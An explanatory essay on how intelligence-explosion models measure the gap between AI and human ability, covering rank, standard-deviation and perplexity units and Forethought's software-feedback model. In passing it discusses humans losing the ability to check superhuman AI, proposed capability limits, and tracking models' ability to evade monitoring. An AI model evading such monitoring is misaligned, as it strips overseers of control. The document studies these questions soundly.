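# How large a gap between AI and humans intelligence explosion models assume, and what it would mean for institutions and economics

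## What an intelligence explosion is and why the size of the gap matters

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Each generation helps build the next, which is better at this research, so progress can speed up without more people working on it. Researchers have modeled this process with equations, and in some of these models AI becomes far more capable than any person.

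A *capability gap* is how far an AI's ability exceeds that of humans, in a stated unit and against a stated group of humans. For example, an AI might translate a thousand times faster than a professional translator. Phrases like "far more capable" and "much smarter than us" are vague without a unit or a comparison group.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the original argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make,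 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

In Good's argument, only the word "far" indicates how large the gap between machine and human intelligence would be. He gave numbers for the machine's cost and value, but not for its intelligence. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, doubling the cost would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one. He also cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and suggested that a million times as much, a "megakeynes", might be a fair value for the machine. He allowed that the value could be negative.

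Good's premises also don't determine how large the gap would become. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale and builds a successor 10 points better, which builds one 5 points better, then 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120. If each machine instead improves on the last by 10 per cent, the fiftieth successor scores more than 11,700. Both series fit Good's premises. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the choice between such cases as the open problem and quoted the philosopher David Chalmers on the missing premise, which is that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

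Even growth of the second kind has to stop somewhere. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chips, training data or the basic design of neural networks could each set a ceiling, and that the ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord adds that discussions sometimes assume the process reaches those limits, and then treat the resulting AI as if it were omniscient.

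### Ability, consequences and economic theory

The gap raises three separate questions. How large a gap do models of an intelligence explosion assume or produce? Would economies, firms, laws and governments differ as much as AI and human abilities do? And would economics, which people developed by studying human economies, still apply?

The size of the gap between AI and human intelligence does not settle how much the economy would change. The economist Robin Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that machines only as intelligent as humans could bring a revolutionary speed-up in economic growth. In an earlier model of his, which Yudkowsky summarises, computers run emulations of scanned human brains as skilled workers. The world economy doubles within months, although no worker is smarter than people alive today.

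Yudkowsky also describes the opposite scenario, an "intelligence fizzle". In this scenario, engineers can build AI with the mind of the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made. Millions of von Neumanns accomplish only a little more than one would, and life goes on mostly as before.

Economic theory could hold or fail whether growth is very fast or ordinary. Supply and demand might still apply in an economy that doubles every few months. The theory might also fail at an ordinary growth rate if one of its unstated assumptions stops being true, such as the assumption that an employer cannot copy a worker.

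### Terms from AI research and economics

One imaginary AI laboratory can illustrate most of the terms that these questions require.

*Effective compute* is the amount of computing power that older algorithms would need to match the performance of newer ones. If the laboratory doubles its chips and finds a training method that needs a third of the computation, its effective compute rises sixfold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, makes the same calculation for the whole field. Each year, hardware improves by about 1.5 times, spending on it grows 2.5 times and algorithms improve 3 times. Multiplied together, these give yearly growth of 11.25 times, which the report rounds down to 10.

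A factor of ten is an *order of magnitude*, so on that estimate effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that in recent years three orders of magnitude, a thousandfold increase, has produced one jump in ability the size of the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. The same change therefore looks much larger when measured in compute than in model generations.

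*Research feedback* begins when a laboratory uses its AI to improve its training methods. Better methods give it better AI, or more copies of the AI it has, which then improve the methods further. An intelligence explosion driven entirely by better algorithms and data, with a fixed stock of chips, is a *software intelligence explosion*. According to Davidson and colleagues, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether doubling the research input more than doubles the output. If it does, each doubling comes sooner than the last; otherwise, automation can still give research a large boost, but progress then slows.

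A small difference in the strength of the feedback loop can matter a great deal. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average, so the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. If that average had been just below one, the reaction would have levelled off. Yudkowsky also warns that AI need not behave like uranium.

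*Diminishing returns* have the opposite effect, because each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Ord describes two sources in a standard model of economic growth. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, which economists call stepping on toes. They also use up the easy ideas first, which is known as fishing out. If our laboratory doubles its staff, it may get only 50% more ideas this year, and next year's ideas will be harder to find.

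A *production function* is a rule that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple one in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally: output = √(labour × compute). If compute stays the same, quadrupling labour doubles output. Cotra therefore infers that if AI has made algorithms improve two to three times faster, it must have multiplied research labour by roughly four to nine.

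That rule implicitly assumes a value for the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the laboratory starts with one unit each of labour (L), compute (C) and output, and AI then multiplies its labour by a million while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Production function | Output after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite: either input can stand in for the other | (L + C) / 2 | about 500,000 |
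| 1: the rule above | √(L × C) | 1,000 |
| 0.5: the inputs replace each other poorly | 2 / (1/L + 1/C) | just under 2 |

Below an elasticity of 1, the scarce input limits total output. In the bottom row, no amount of extra labour, however skilled, could more than double the laboratory's output. Anyone who infers a million-fold larger economy from a million-fold gain in cognitive labour is assuming a value for the elasticity, explicitly or not.

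An *institution* is a lasting rule or organisation that structures dealings between agents, such as a firm, a court, property or a government. If the laboratory rents chips from a cloud company, the laboratory, the cloud company and the court that can enforce their contract are all institutions. The rental works because each side expects the court to hold the other to the contract.

### Slightly better, a million times over, or beyond any team

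If an AI were slightly better than the best human expert in a profession such as patent law, a firm would treat it much like a star employee. Other specialists could still follow its reasoning and catch many of its errors, and a judge deciding whether its advice was negligent could call one of them as a witness. The AI's price would matter more to the firm than its small advantage in skill. Good recalls a guest on British television in 1962 saying that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. That objection still applies to an AI that is expensive and only slightly better than human experts.

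A million copies of that expert would be no cleverer than the original, and a human specialist with enough time could follow any one piece of their work, but there would be too much of it for people to keep up with. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade held for another, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold. For each AI instance running today, that would be enough in principle to run more instances than there are people on Earth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers, even with no software feedback loop and no further growth in computing power.

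A firm that can copy its best engineer overnight has no need to recruit or train, but every copy has the same blind spots. Courts and patent offices would face more filings than their staff could read. Rules that count people, such as one vote per adult, depend on nobody being able to duplicate a person at will, so a legislature would have to decide how to count copies.

*Superintelligence* usually means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term for systems more capable than large organisations of people. No human team could match such a system, so hiring more reviewers or giving them more time would not help. A board of directors could not tell whether the AI's plan was sound or ruinous on its merits, and a court would find no human expert able to say whether the AI had been careless.

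The damage would be uneven, because checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. A computer can verify a formal proof that no mathematician could have discovered. No comparable test exists for a corporate strategy or a draft constitution, so people would have to judge those by their results or take them on trust.

Many copies of an expert may not add up to a mind more capable than any team, because copies duplicate one another's work much as people do. Cotra makes the related point that a tenfold boost to a researcher's labour is worth more than nine extra colleagues, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person. The boost is closer to letting that researcher live through ten days while everyone else lives through one.

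### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is now very strong in mathematics and software. The recent feats that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch of runs, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI has also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them.

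In other fields, the AI's abilities are less consistent. Ord notes that much of the recent progress came from training on tasks where a computer can mark the answer. Performance may level off on tasks where nobody has a reliable way to score the output. One AI can therefore be ahead of the best specialists in one field and behind a competent professional in another, and a single figure for "the gap" would hide this.

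AI also does a growing share of AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though no system can yet design and develop its own successor unaided. The amount of code shipped is a poor measure of progress, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence. A small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for the assessment.

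The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, sets out how soft the headline number is. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. Still, the investigators saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.)

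The research feedback in Good's argument has therefore begun, with people still involved, but it is becoming harder to tell how far it has advanced AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from late November, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure.

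## Units for saying how far an AI exceeds humans

People often describe progress in AI by comparing models with children: OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 was a preschooler, and GPT-4 of 2023 was a clever high-school student. The comparison conveys a large change quickly, but it doesn't extend very far beyond human ability, because no stage of education is as far above a professor as high school is above preschool. The stages also provide only a ranking, so nobody can add or multiply the steps between them. And a child's abilities mostly grow together, while an AI can solve research problems in mathematics and still miscount the cups in a photograph.

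### Rank, copies and speed

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compared several more exact units in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a speculative post from June 2025. He guesses that once AI does all the research at an AI company, better software could multiply effective compute by a million (six orders of magnitude) within a year.

The company could use the gain to run more copies of its AI, run each copy faster or make each copy more capable. Greenblatt assumes a mix in which each tenfold gain brings 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold better rank among human professionals. For example, an AI equal to the world's 1,000th best software engineer would become equal to the 50th best.

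No rank is higher than first, so Greenblatt extends the scale by imagining more Earths. An AI ranked ten times better than first would match the best engineer from ten Earths, each with its own engineers.

The post also expresses the gain in standard deviations instead of rank, at about 1.2 per order of magnitude. A standard deviation is the usual unit of spread in a population. If ability follows a normal distribution, about 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above average, about 2% are more than two, and about one in 30,000 is more than four.

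| | When AI takes over the research | Change over six orders of magnitude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running in parallel | 20,000 | about 1,000 times | 20 million |
| Speed of each copy relative to a person | 50 times | about 4 times | 200 times |
| Copies × speed | 1 million workers | about 4,000 times | 4 billion workers |
| Rank in AI research | 10th best | about 100 million times | best of 10 million Earths |
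| Rank in other research fields | 100th best | about 100 million times | best of 1 million Earths |
| Standard deviations from the best human in AI research | 0.5 below | 7.2 up | 6.7 above |
| Standard deviations from the best human in other research fields | 1 below | 7.2 up | 6.2 above |

Greenblatt summarizes the last two rows as about 6 standard deviations above the human range. All the figures are rough. Tripling six times gives 729 rather than 1,000, and without rounding the final workforce would be about 2.8 billion. Greenblatt gets the starting speed by multiplying four guesses and rounding the result down from 60 to 50. The guesses are 3 times for working around the clock, 5 for raw speed, 2 for better coordination and 2 for adjusting how much computation each task gets.

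Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the amount of work the AI could do if the work divided perfectly among workers. Speed also matters on its own when each step has to wait for the one before. At 200 times human speed, a copy could do a year of such step-by-step thinking in less than two days, while a team of humans could not finish it that quickly however many people were added.

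The product leaves out quality, since 4 billion mediocre researchers count the same as 4 billion brilliant ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

### Where rank and standard deviations part

In a profession of 2 million people whose ability follows a normal distribution, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th. Two standard deviations above is about 50,000th, three is 2,700th and four is 63rd. Five is just above the best person in the field. Each further standard deviation takes a larger proportional improvement in rank than the one before. Going from one to two takes roughly a sixfold improvement, and going from three to four takes a 43-fold one.

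Greenblatt's two rates roughly agree for good professionals but not at much higher skill levels. Starting from 1.5 standard deviations above the median, a gain of 1.2 standard deviations improves rank about 19-fold, close to the 20-fold improvement Greenblatt assumes. Starting from 4 standard deviations above the median, the same gain improves rank more than 300-fold.

Let *x* be the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute, and let *a* be a constant. The share of people who are better than the AI shrinks as 10^(−*ax*) in the rank model and roughly as 10^(−(*ax*)²) in the standard-deviation model. Squaring matters little when *ax* is near 1 but enormously when *ax* is large. The next table applies both rates to an AI that starts at about 100th place in the field of 2 million.

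| Orders of magnitude gained | Rank model: standard deviations above median | Rank model: Earths needed to find a human equal | Standard-deviation model: standard deviations above median | Standard-deviation model: Earths needed to find a human equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 4 | 6.4 | 6,400 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 1,600 | 8.8 | 700 billion |
| 6 | 7.1 | 640,000 | 11.2 | more than 10²² |

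The same gain in compute therefore puts the AI either about 2 or about 6 standard deviations above the best person in the field, depending on the model.

Greenblatt prefers standard deviations overall, but suspects they make progress look too fast near the top of the human range, where rank may fit the historical record better. Above that range, rank seems to make progress look too slow, judging by the board game Go. The best Go program that engineers could now build might have 3 to 8 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first one to beat the best human. Greenblatt expects it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under the rank model, reaching that level would take about seven orders of magnitude more effective compute.

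The comparison to many Earths also fails for large enough gaps. Greenblatt estimates that human variation reaches its limit at about 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median, because human brains have physical limits. If so, no number of Earths would produce a person at 11 standard deviations, and a figure that high extrapolates the trait behind human differences beyond what a human brain could reach.

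### The evidence behind the rates

The figure of 1.2 is based largely on school and university exams. Greenblatt converted the exam percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into standard deviations and took the differences. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, a US university admissions test, and 1.2 higher on the LSAT, the law school equivalent. It scored 1.0 higher on the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate admissions, and 1.4 higher on the verbal part. It scored 1.9 higher on Advanced Placement calculus.

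GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more. Dividing GPT-4's smallest lead by the larger compute gap gives 0.3 standard deviations per order of magnitude, and dividing its largest lead by the smaller gap gives 1.9. At those rates, an AI with six orders of magnitude more effective compute would gain from 2 to more than 11 standard deviations.

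Exam results also compare an AI with the wrong population, everyone who sits the test. The conversion concerns the spread within a profession, whose members have already passed through years of selection. Greenblatt acknowledges this and speaks of "huge error bars".

Later models offer some support. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about one standard deviation higher than the previous model on programming contests and on a mathematics competition. OpenAI said the compute for o1 and o3 differed by a factor of ten, but Greenblatt had to guess the difference between o1-preview and o1. Computers can mark the answers to both kinds of test, and AI has improved fastest on tasks like that.

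Two other methods give higher rates. One standard deviation of human brain volume is about 12%, and is associated with about 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 20 steps of 12%, so it would add about 6 standard deviations of IQ per order of magnitude, or as few as 2 under other assumptions about how brain size relates to compute. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, went from about the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat above the best with a little less than three times the training. That implies about 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude, although Greenblatt thinks Go programs in general crossed the human range more slowly.

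The estimates run from 0.3 to 6, and they come almost entirely from AI at or below the level of the best humans. Six standard deviations above the human range is useful for working out consequences, but the evidence for it is too weak to treat it as a forecast.

### Multiples of the gap between the median and the best

A forecaster can also use the distance between an ordinary professional and the best one as the unit. The AI Futures Project does this in defining the milestones of its model:

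- A *superhuman AI researcher* matches the research taste of the best human researcher at a leading AI company and can do all of the company's AI research.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is above that best researcher by a gap "2x greater" than the gap between the best researcher and the median one.
- A *top-human-expert-dominating AI* can match or beat the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.
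- *Superintelligence* has a lead over the best humans that is "2x greater" than their own lead over the median professional, again in nearly every kind of mental work.

"2x greater" could mean either twice as large or three times as large. The project's notes settle this with an equation, in which *s* is a position in standard deviations:

*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × (*s*(best human) − *s*(median human))

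The gap between the AI and the best human is therefore twice the gap between the best human and the median, which puts the AI three times as far above the median as the best human is.

To place an AI on this scale, the forecasters imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from whatever process produced the company's researchers. They find the AI's percentile among those people and convert it into standard deviations using the normal distribution. This procedure fails if human ability has a ceiling. An AI even slightly above the ceiling would outrank everyone they could draw, so the conversion would place it infinitely many standard deviations above the median.

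The multiple also depends heavily on the comparison group. In AI research, Greenblatt's AI is 11.7 standard deviations above the median of the field of 2 million people. The best person in the field is about 5 above that median, so the AI is 6.7 above the best person, or 1.3 times the gap between median and best. Greenblatt guesses that the median employee of an AI company is 1.5 above the field's median and the company's few best researchers are 4.5 above it. Compared with the company's employees, the AI is 7.2 above the best and the gap between median and best is 3, so the multiple is 2.4.

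The same AI is thus past the threshold of 2 when compared with the company, but it would need almost three more orders of magnitude of effective compute to reach that threshold when compared with the whole field. If the company hired more researchers of the same kind, superintelligence on this definition would become harder to reach, because the best member of a larger group is typically further above the median. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 people is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the median, the best of 10,000 about 3.7 and the best of 2 million about 4.9.

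The AI Futures Project partly avoids the problem by fixing the comparison group in its definition of superintelligence. It defines the "median professional" as the median that a profession would have if everyone who took the SAT had trained for it. An AI counts as superintelligent if, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at the required level.

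Greenblatt also describes a way to use this unit without exam data. Suppose AI takes two years, at the normal pace of progress, to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best. If AI then makes five years of normal progress in one year, it gains 2.5 of these gaps. If AI instead crossed the gap in one calendar year while progress was running at three times the normal pace, the gap equals three years of normal progress, and the same five years gain about 1.7 gaps. Nobody can apply the method until AI has crossed the gap.

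### Whole organisations as the comparison

People do most difficult work in groups, so individual professionals are in one respect a low bar. Genewein and colleagues instead compare superintelligence with an organisation. They set the threshold at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. The system should also be faster, perhaps ten times or more, so it would have about a year to work on the same problem.

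The imagined experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without that restriction, the threshold would keep rising as better tools made people more capable. The experts could even build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once working with a large group of people no longer improves its results. They rejected this definition partly because people might keep contributing with AI's help for a long time, which could make the threshold much higher.

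Thirty thousand experts working for ten years would put in 300,000 years of work. Greenblatt's 4 billion workers could match that in about 40 minutes. If the problem required ten years of thinking in sequence, one copy at 200 times human speed would still need 18 days. Both figures assume that the copies cooperate as well as the experts and never wait for an experiment.

Comparing AI with organisations rather than individuals is closer to what firms and governments would face. But this comparison sets only one threshold, so it does not measure how far a system exceeds it. The test is also impossible to run, because no one can make tens of thousands of experts work with only the technology of 2010.

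Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score as a continuous scale of intelligence. The score is an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. They use it only to show that it makes sense to speak of degrees of intelligence above the human level, and do not try to calculate it for any system.

### Whether one number can describe the gap

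A single figure works best when an AI is about equally far ahead at everything. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this condition with questions that people find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three close variants, such as the same task with different names or a different layout. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. To pass a family under a stricter test, a model had to answer all four questions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. The same five models passed 86% of families on average.

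If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row for only about 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions that a model repeatedly gets wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.

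People averaged 90.8% on the original questions, spending about a minute on each and using no tools. The best models therefore did better than the typical person on a single try, even on questions meant to be easy for people. There is no equivalent human figure for the 86%, because no one answered the same question more than once.

Kelly and colleagues used an original question only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four tries and at least three of four people solved it. The exam is good evidence that even the best models have persistent weak spots, but because the questions were selected this way, it doesn't show how often those weak spots matter in ordinary work.

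The best way to summarize such a profile depends on the purpose. An average over the exam would place the best models ahead of people. The AI Futures Project and Genewein and colleagues both define superintelligence as superiority at virtually all tasks, so whether an AI qualifies depends on its weakest abilities. An AI could be 6 standard deviations above the best mathematician and still fall short because it misreads charts. Greenblatt expects similar unevenness even within a single profession, with AI already far better than people at some parts of the work by the time it matches top experts overall.

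*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects human performance as the natural reference point. On this view, human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities that evolution and circumstance happened to produce, and there is no reason for AI to have the same ones. The paper proposes measuring how quickly, and with how few resources, a system learns important new tasks. That would suit a comparison between two AI systems, but a firm deciding whether to replace a lawyer still needs to know how the AI compares with lawyers. A single number can express that comparison for one kind of task and one group of people.

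### Perplexity as a measure for limits

The choice of unit became a practical matter in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested a common measure, perplexity, which OpenAI regards as its "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a level for the first limit or name anyone to check compliance.

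Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*. A lower loss means better predictions. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

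*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that modern AI gets most of its ability from learning to predict text well, so measuring prediction is the key to tracking progress. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, so a small numerical change accompanied a very large change in what the models could do.

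Perplexity has no human reference point. A loss of 0.76 measures how well a model predicts a particular body of text, so we need further evidence to learn how far that model exceeds people. OpenAI's proposal adds a human reference point by tying the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do.

Low perplexity does not guarantee correct answers. Suppose one model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 99% in four cases out of five and 45% in the fifth, while a second model always gives it 60%. The first has a much lower average loss (0.17 against 0.51), and so lower perplexity, but it picks the right answer only 80% of the time, while the second always picks it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses the problem more generally and finds that choosing models by perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model.

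Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three objections to using it as a limit. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful outputs. Developers can also shift the number by changing the training or the format of the test. Finally, a cap on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

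Kaplan supported the first objection by setting the losses of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different scores. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores well below it on the index. Pachocki also notes in his essay that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

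The companies' figures are not comparable, because each company tests on its own code. OpenAI, for example, has used internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Outsiders can compare how fast each company's losses fall, but cannot tell which company's model is ahead.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress perplexity doesn't measure in models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose about half as fast as the overall trend (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

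Perplexity remains useful as one measure among several, and Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes it as such in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Kaplan wants companies to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In models of an intelligence explosion, that speedup drives the growing gap between AI and humans.

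## How models of self-improving software arrive at a gap

In a model of an intelligence explosion, the gap between AI and people can be either an assumption or a result. The AI Futures Project defined superintelligence as a lead of a set size and built a model to estimate when AI will reach it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden for the research organisation Forethought, instead estimates how far AI would get on a fixed stock of chips before progress ran out. The estimate depends heavily on a limit that Davidson and Houlden set largely by guesswork.

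### The starting system and the equations

The calculation begins on the day an AI company hands all its research to AI. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as that researcher but thinking 30 times as fast, so its research labour rises 900-fold. The calculation assumes that from then on the company gets no new chips and never pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

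Three equations govern what happens next. *S* is the level of the company's software, *L* its research labour, *C* its computing power for experiments and *R* the combined research input. Without the constants that only set the units, they are:

- d*S*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *S*^(1−β)
- *R* = *L*^α × *C*^(1−α)
- *L* = *S*

The top equation gives how fast software improves. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and β is above 0 because improvements get harder to find. The middle equation combines labour with computing power. When α is at its median value of 0.5, this is the same square-root rule that Cotra used for AI research. In the last equation, AI now supplies the labour, which closes the feedback loop.

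Software "doubles" in this model when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. The equations therefore represent gains in skill and speed as extra copies.

Suppose software has just doubled. Labour has doubled too, and with λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5 this speeds research up by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23%. Meanwhile the remaining improvements have become harder to find, which at a β of 0.25 slows research by a factor of 2^0.25, or 16%. On balance the next doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. The general rule is:

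next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

Here *p* is λα, the benefit of adding parallel labour, and *r* is λα/β, the returns to software research. When *r* is above 1, the exponent is negative and progress accelerates.

If *r* stayed fixed above 1, these equations would produce infinitely good software in a finite time. Forethought prevents this by setting a ceiling on software quality and lowering *r* by the same amount each time quality doubles, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling.

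### A run with the median values

The median estimates are an initial speed-up of 8, an *r* of 1.2, a *p* of 0.3 and a ceiling 11 years of AI progress away. Under human researchers, software had been doubling about every three months, so the first doubling takes a little over 11 days. The paper also credits software with half of recent AI progress and growing computing power with the other half. A year of overall progress at the old pace therefore equals eight doublings of software, and the ceiling is 88 doublings away. Working through the rule from there gives this course:

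| Doubling | *r* at its start | Days it takes | Days since the start | Progress so far, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11 | 0.1 |
| 2nd | 1.19 | 11.0 | 22 | 0.3 |
| 3rd | 1.17 | 10.7 | 33 | 0.4 |
| 4th | 1.16 | 10.3 | 43 | 0.5 |
| 5th | 1.15 | 10.1 | 54 | 0.6 |
| 16th | 1.00 | 8.6 | 153 | 2.0 |
| 31st | 0.79 | 12.3 | 299 | 3.9 |
| 36th | 0.72 | 17.0 | 374 | 4.5 |
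| 50th | 0.53 | 94 | 978 | 6.3 |

The company makes about 4.4 years of progress in the first year, but little of that comes from acceleration. If every doubling had taken the same 11.4 days as the first, the total would still have been 4 years. Nearly all of the gain comes from the eightfold jump on the day the AI took over, which is an input to the model.

Progress is fastest around the 16th doubling and then slows. The 50th doubling takes more than three months, so by then the AI is improving its software more slowly than people did before it replaced them. It has made about 6 years of progress at the recent rate of tenfold growth per year, which is a million-fold rise in effective compute. The remaining 5 years of progress before the ceiling are practically out of reach without more chips. Greenblatt's conversion, which the paper borrows, equates the million-fold rise with AI researchers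 far better than the best humans, but the paper's equations contain only the quantity of software.

A single run is weak evidence, so Forethought ran the model many times with the four inputs drawn at random. The initial speed-up ranged from 2 to 32, *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, *p* from 0.15 to 0.6 and the ceiling from 6 to 16 years of progress. About 60% of the runs produced at least three years of progress in one year, and about 40% produced that much within four months. About 20% produced at least ten years of progress in one year. Getting 30 years of progress in a year would need a ceiling 30 orders of magnitude away, or a new kind of AI whose gains don't depend on effective compute.

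### Evidence for the speed-up and the returns

The estimate of the initial speed-up is based mostly on opinion. Five AI researchers estimated how much faster software would improve with the 900-fold increase in labour, and their answers averaged a factor of 10. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the figure rose to 28. A simple calculation with the square-root rule gives 15. Thinking 30 times faster contributes a factor of 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers contributes only 2.8 because they duplicate work.

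The paper also takes two figures from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its "superhuman coders" write code as well as a company's best engineers, but there are 30 times as many of them and each works 30 times as fast. The AI Futures Project estimated that they would make progress 5 times faster. "Superhuman AI researchers" are as numerous and as fast but also match the best human researcher, and the estimate for them was 417 times faster. Most of the difference comes from research taste. Forethought chose a median speed-up of 8 times, towards the low end of these estimates, partly because weaker AI will already have made the easier improvements.

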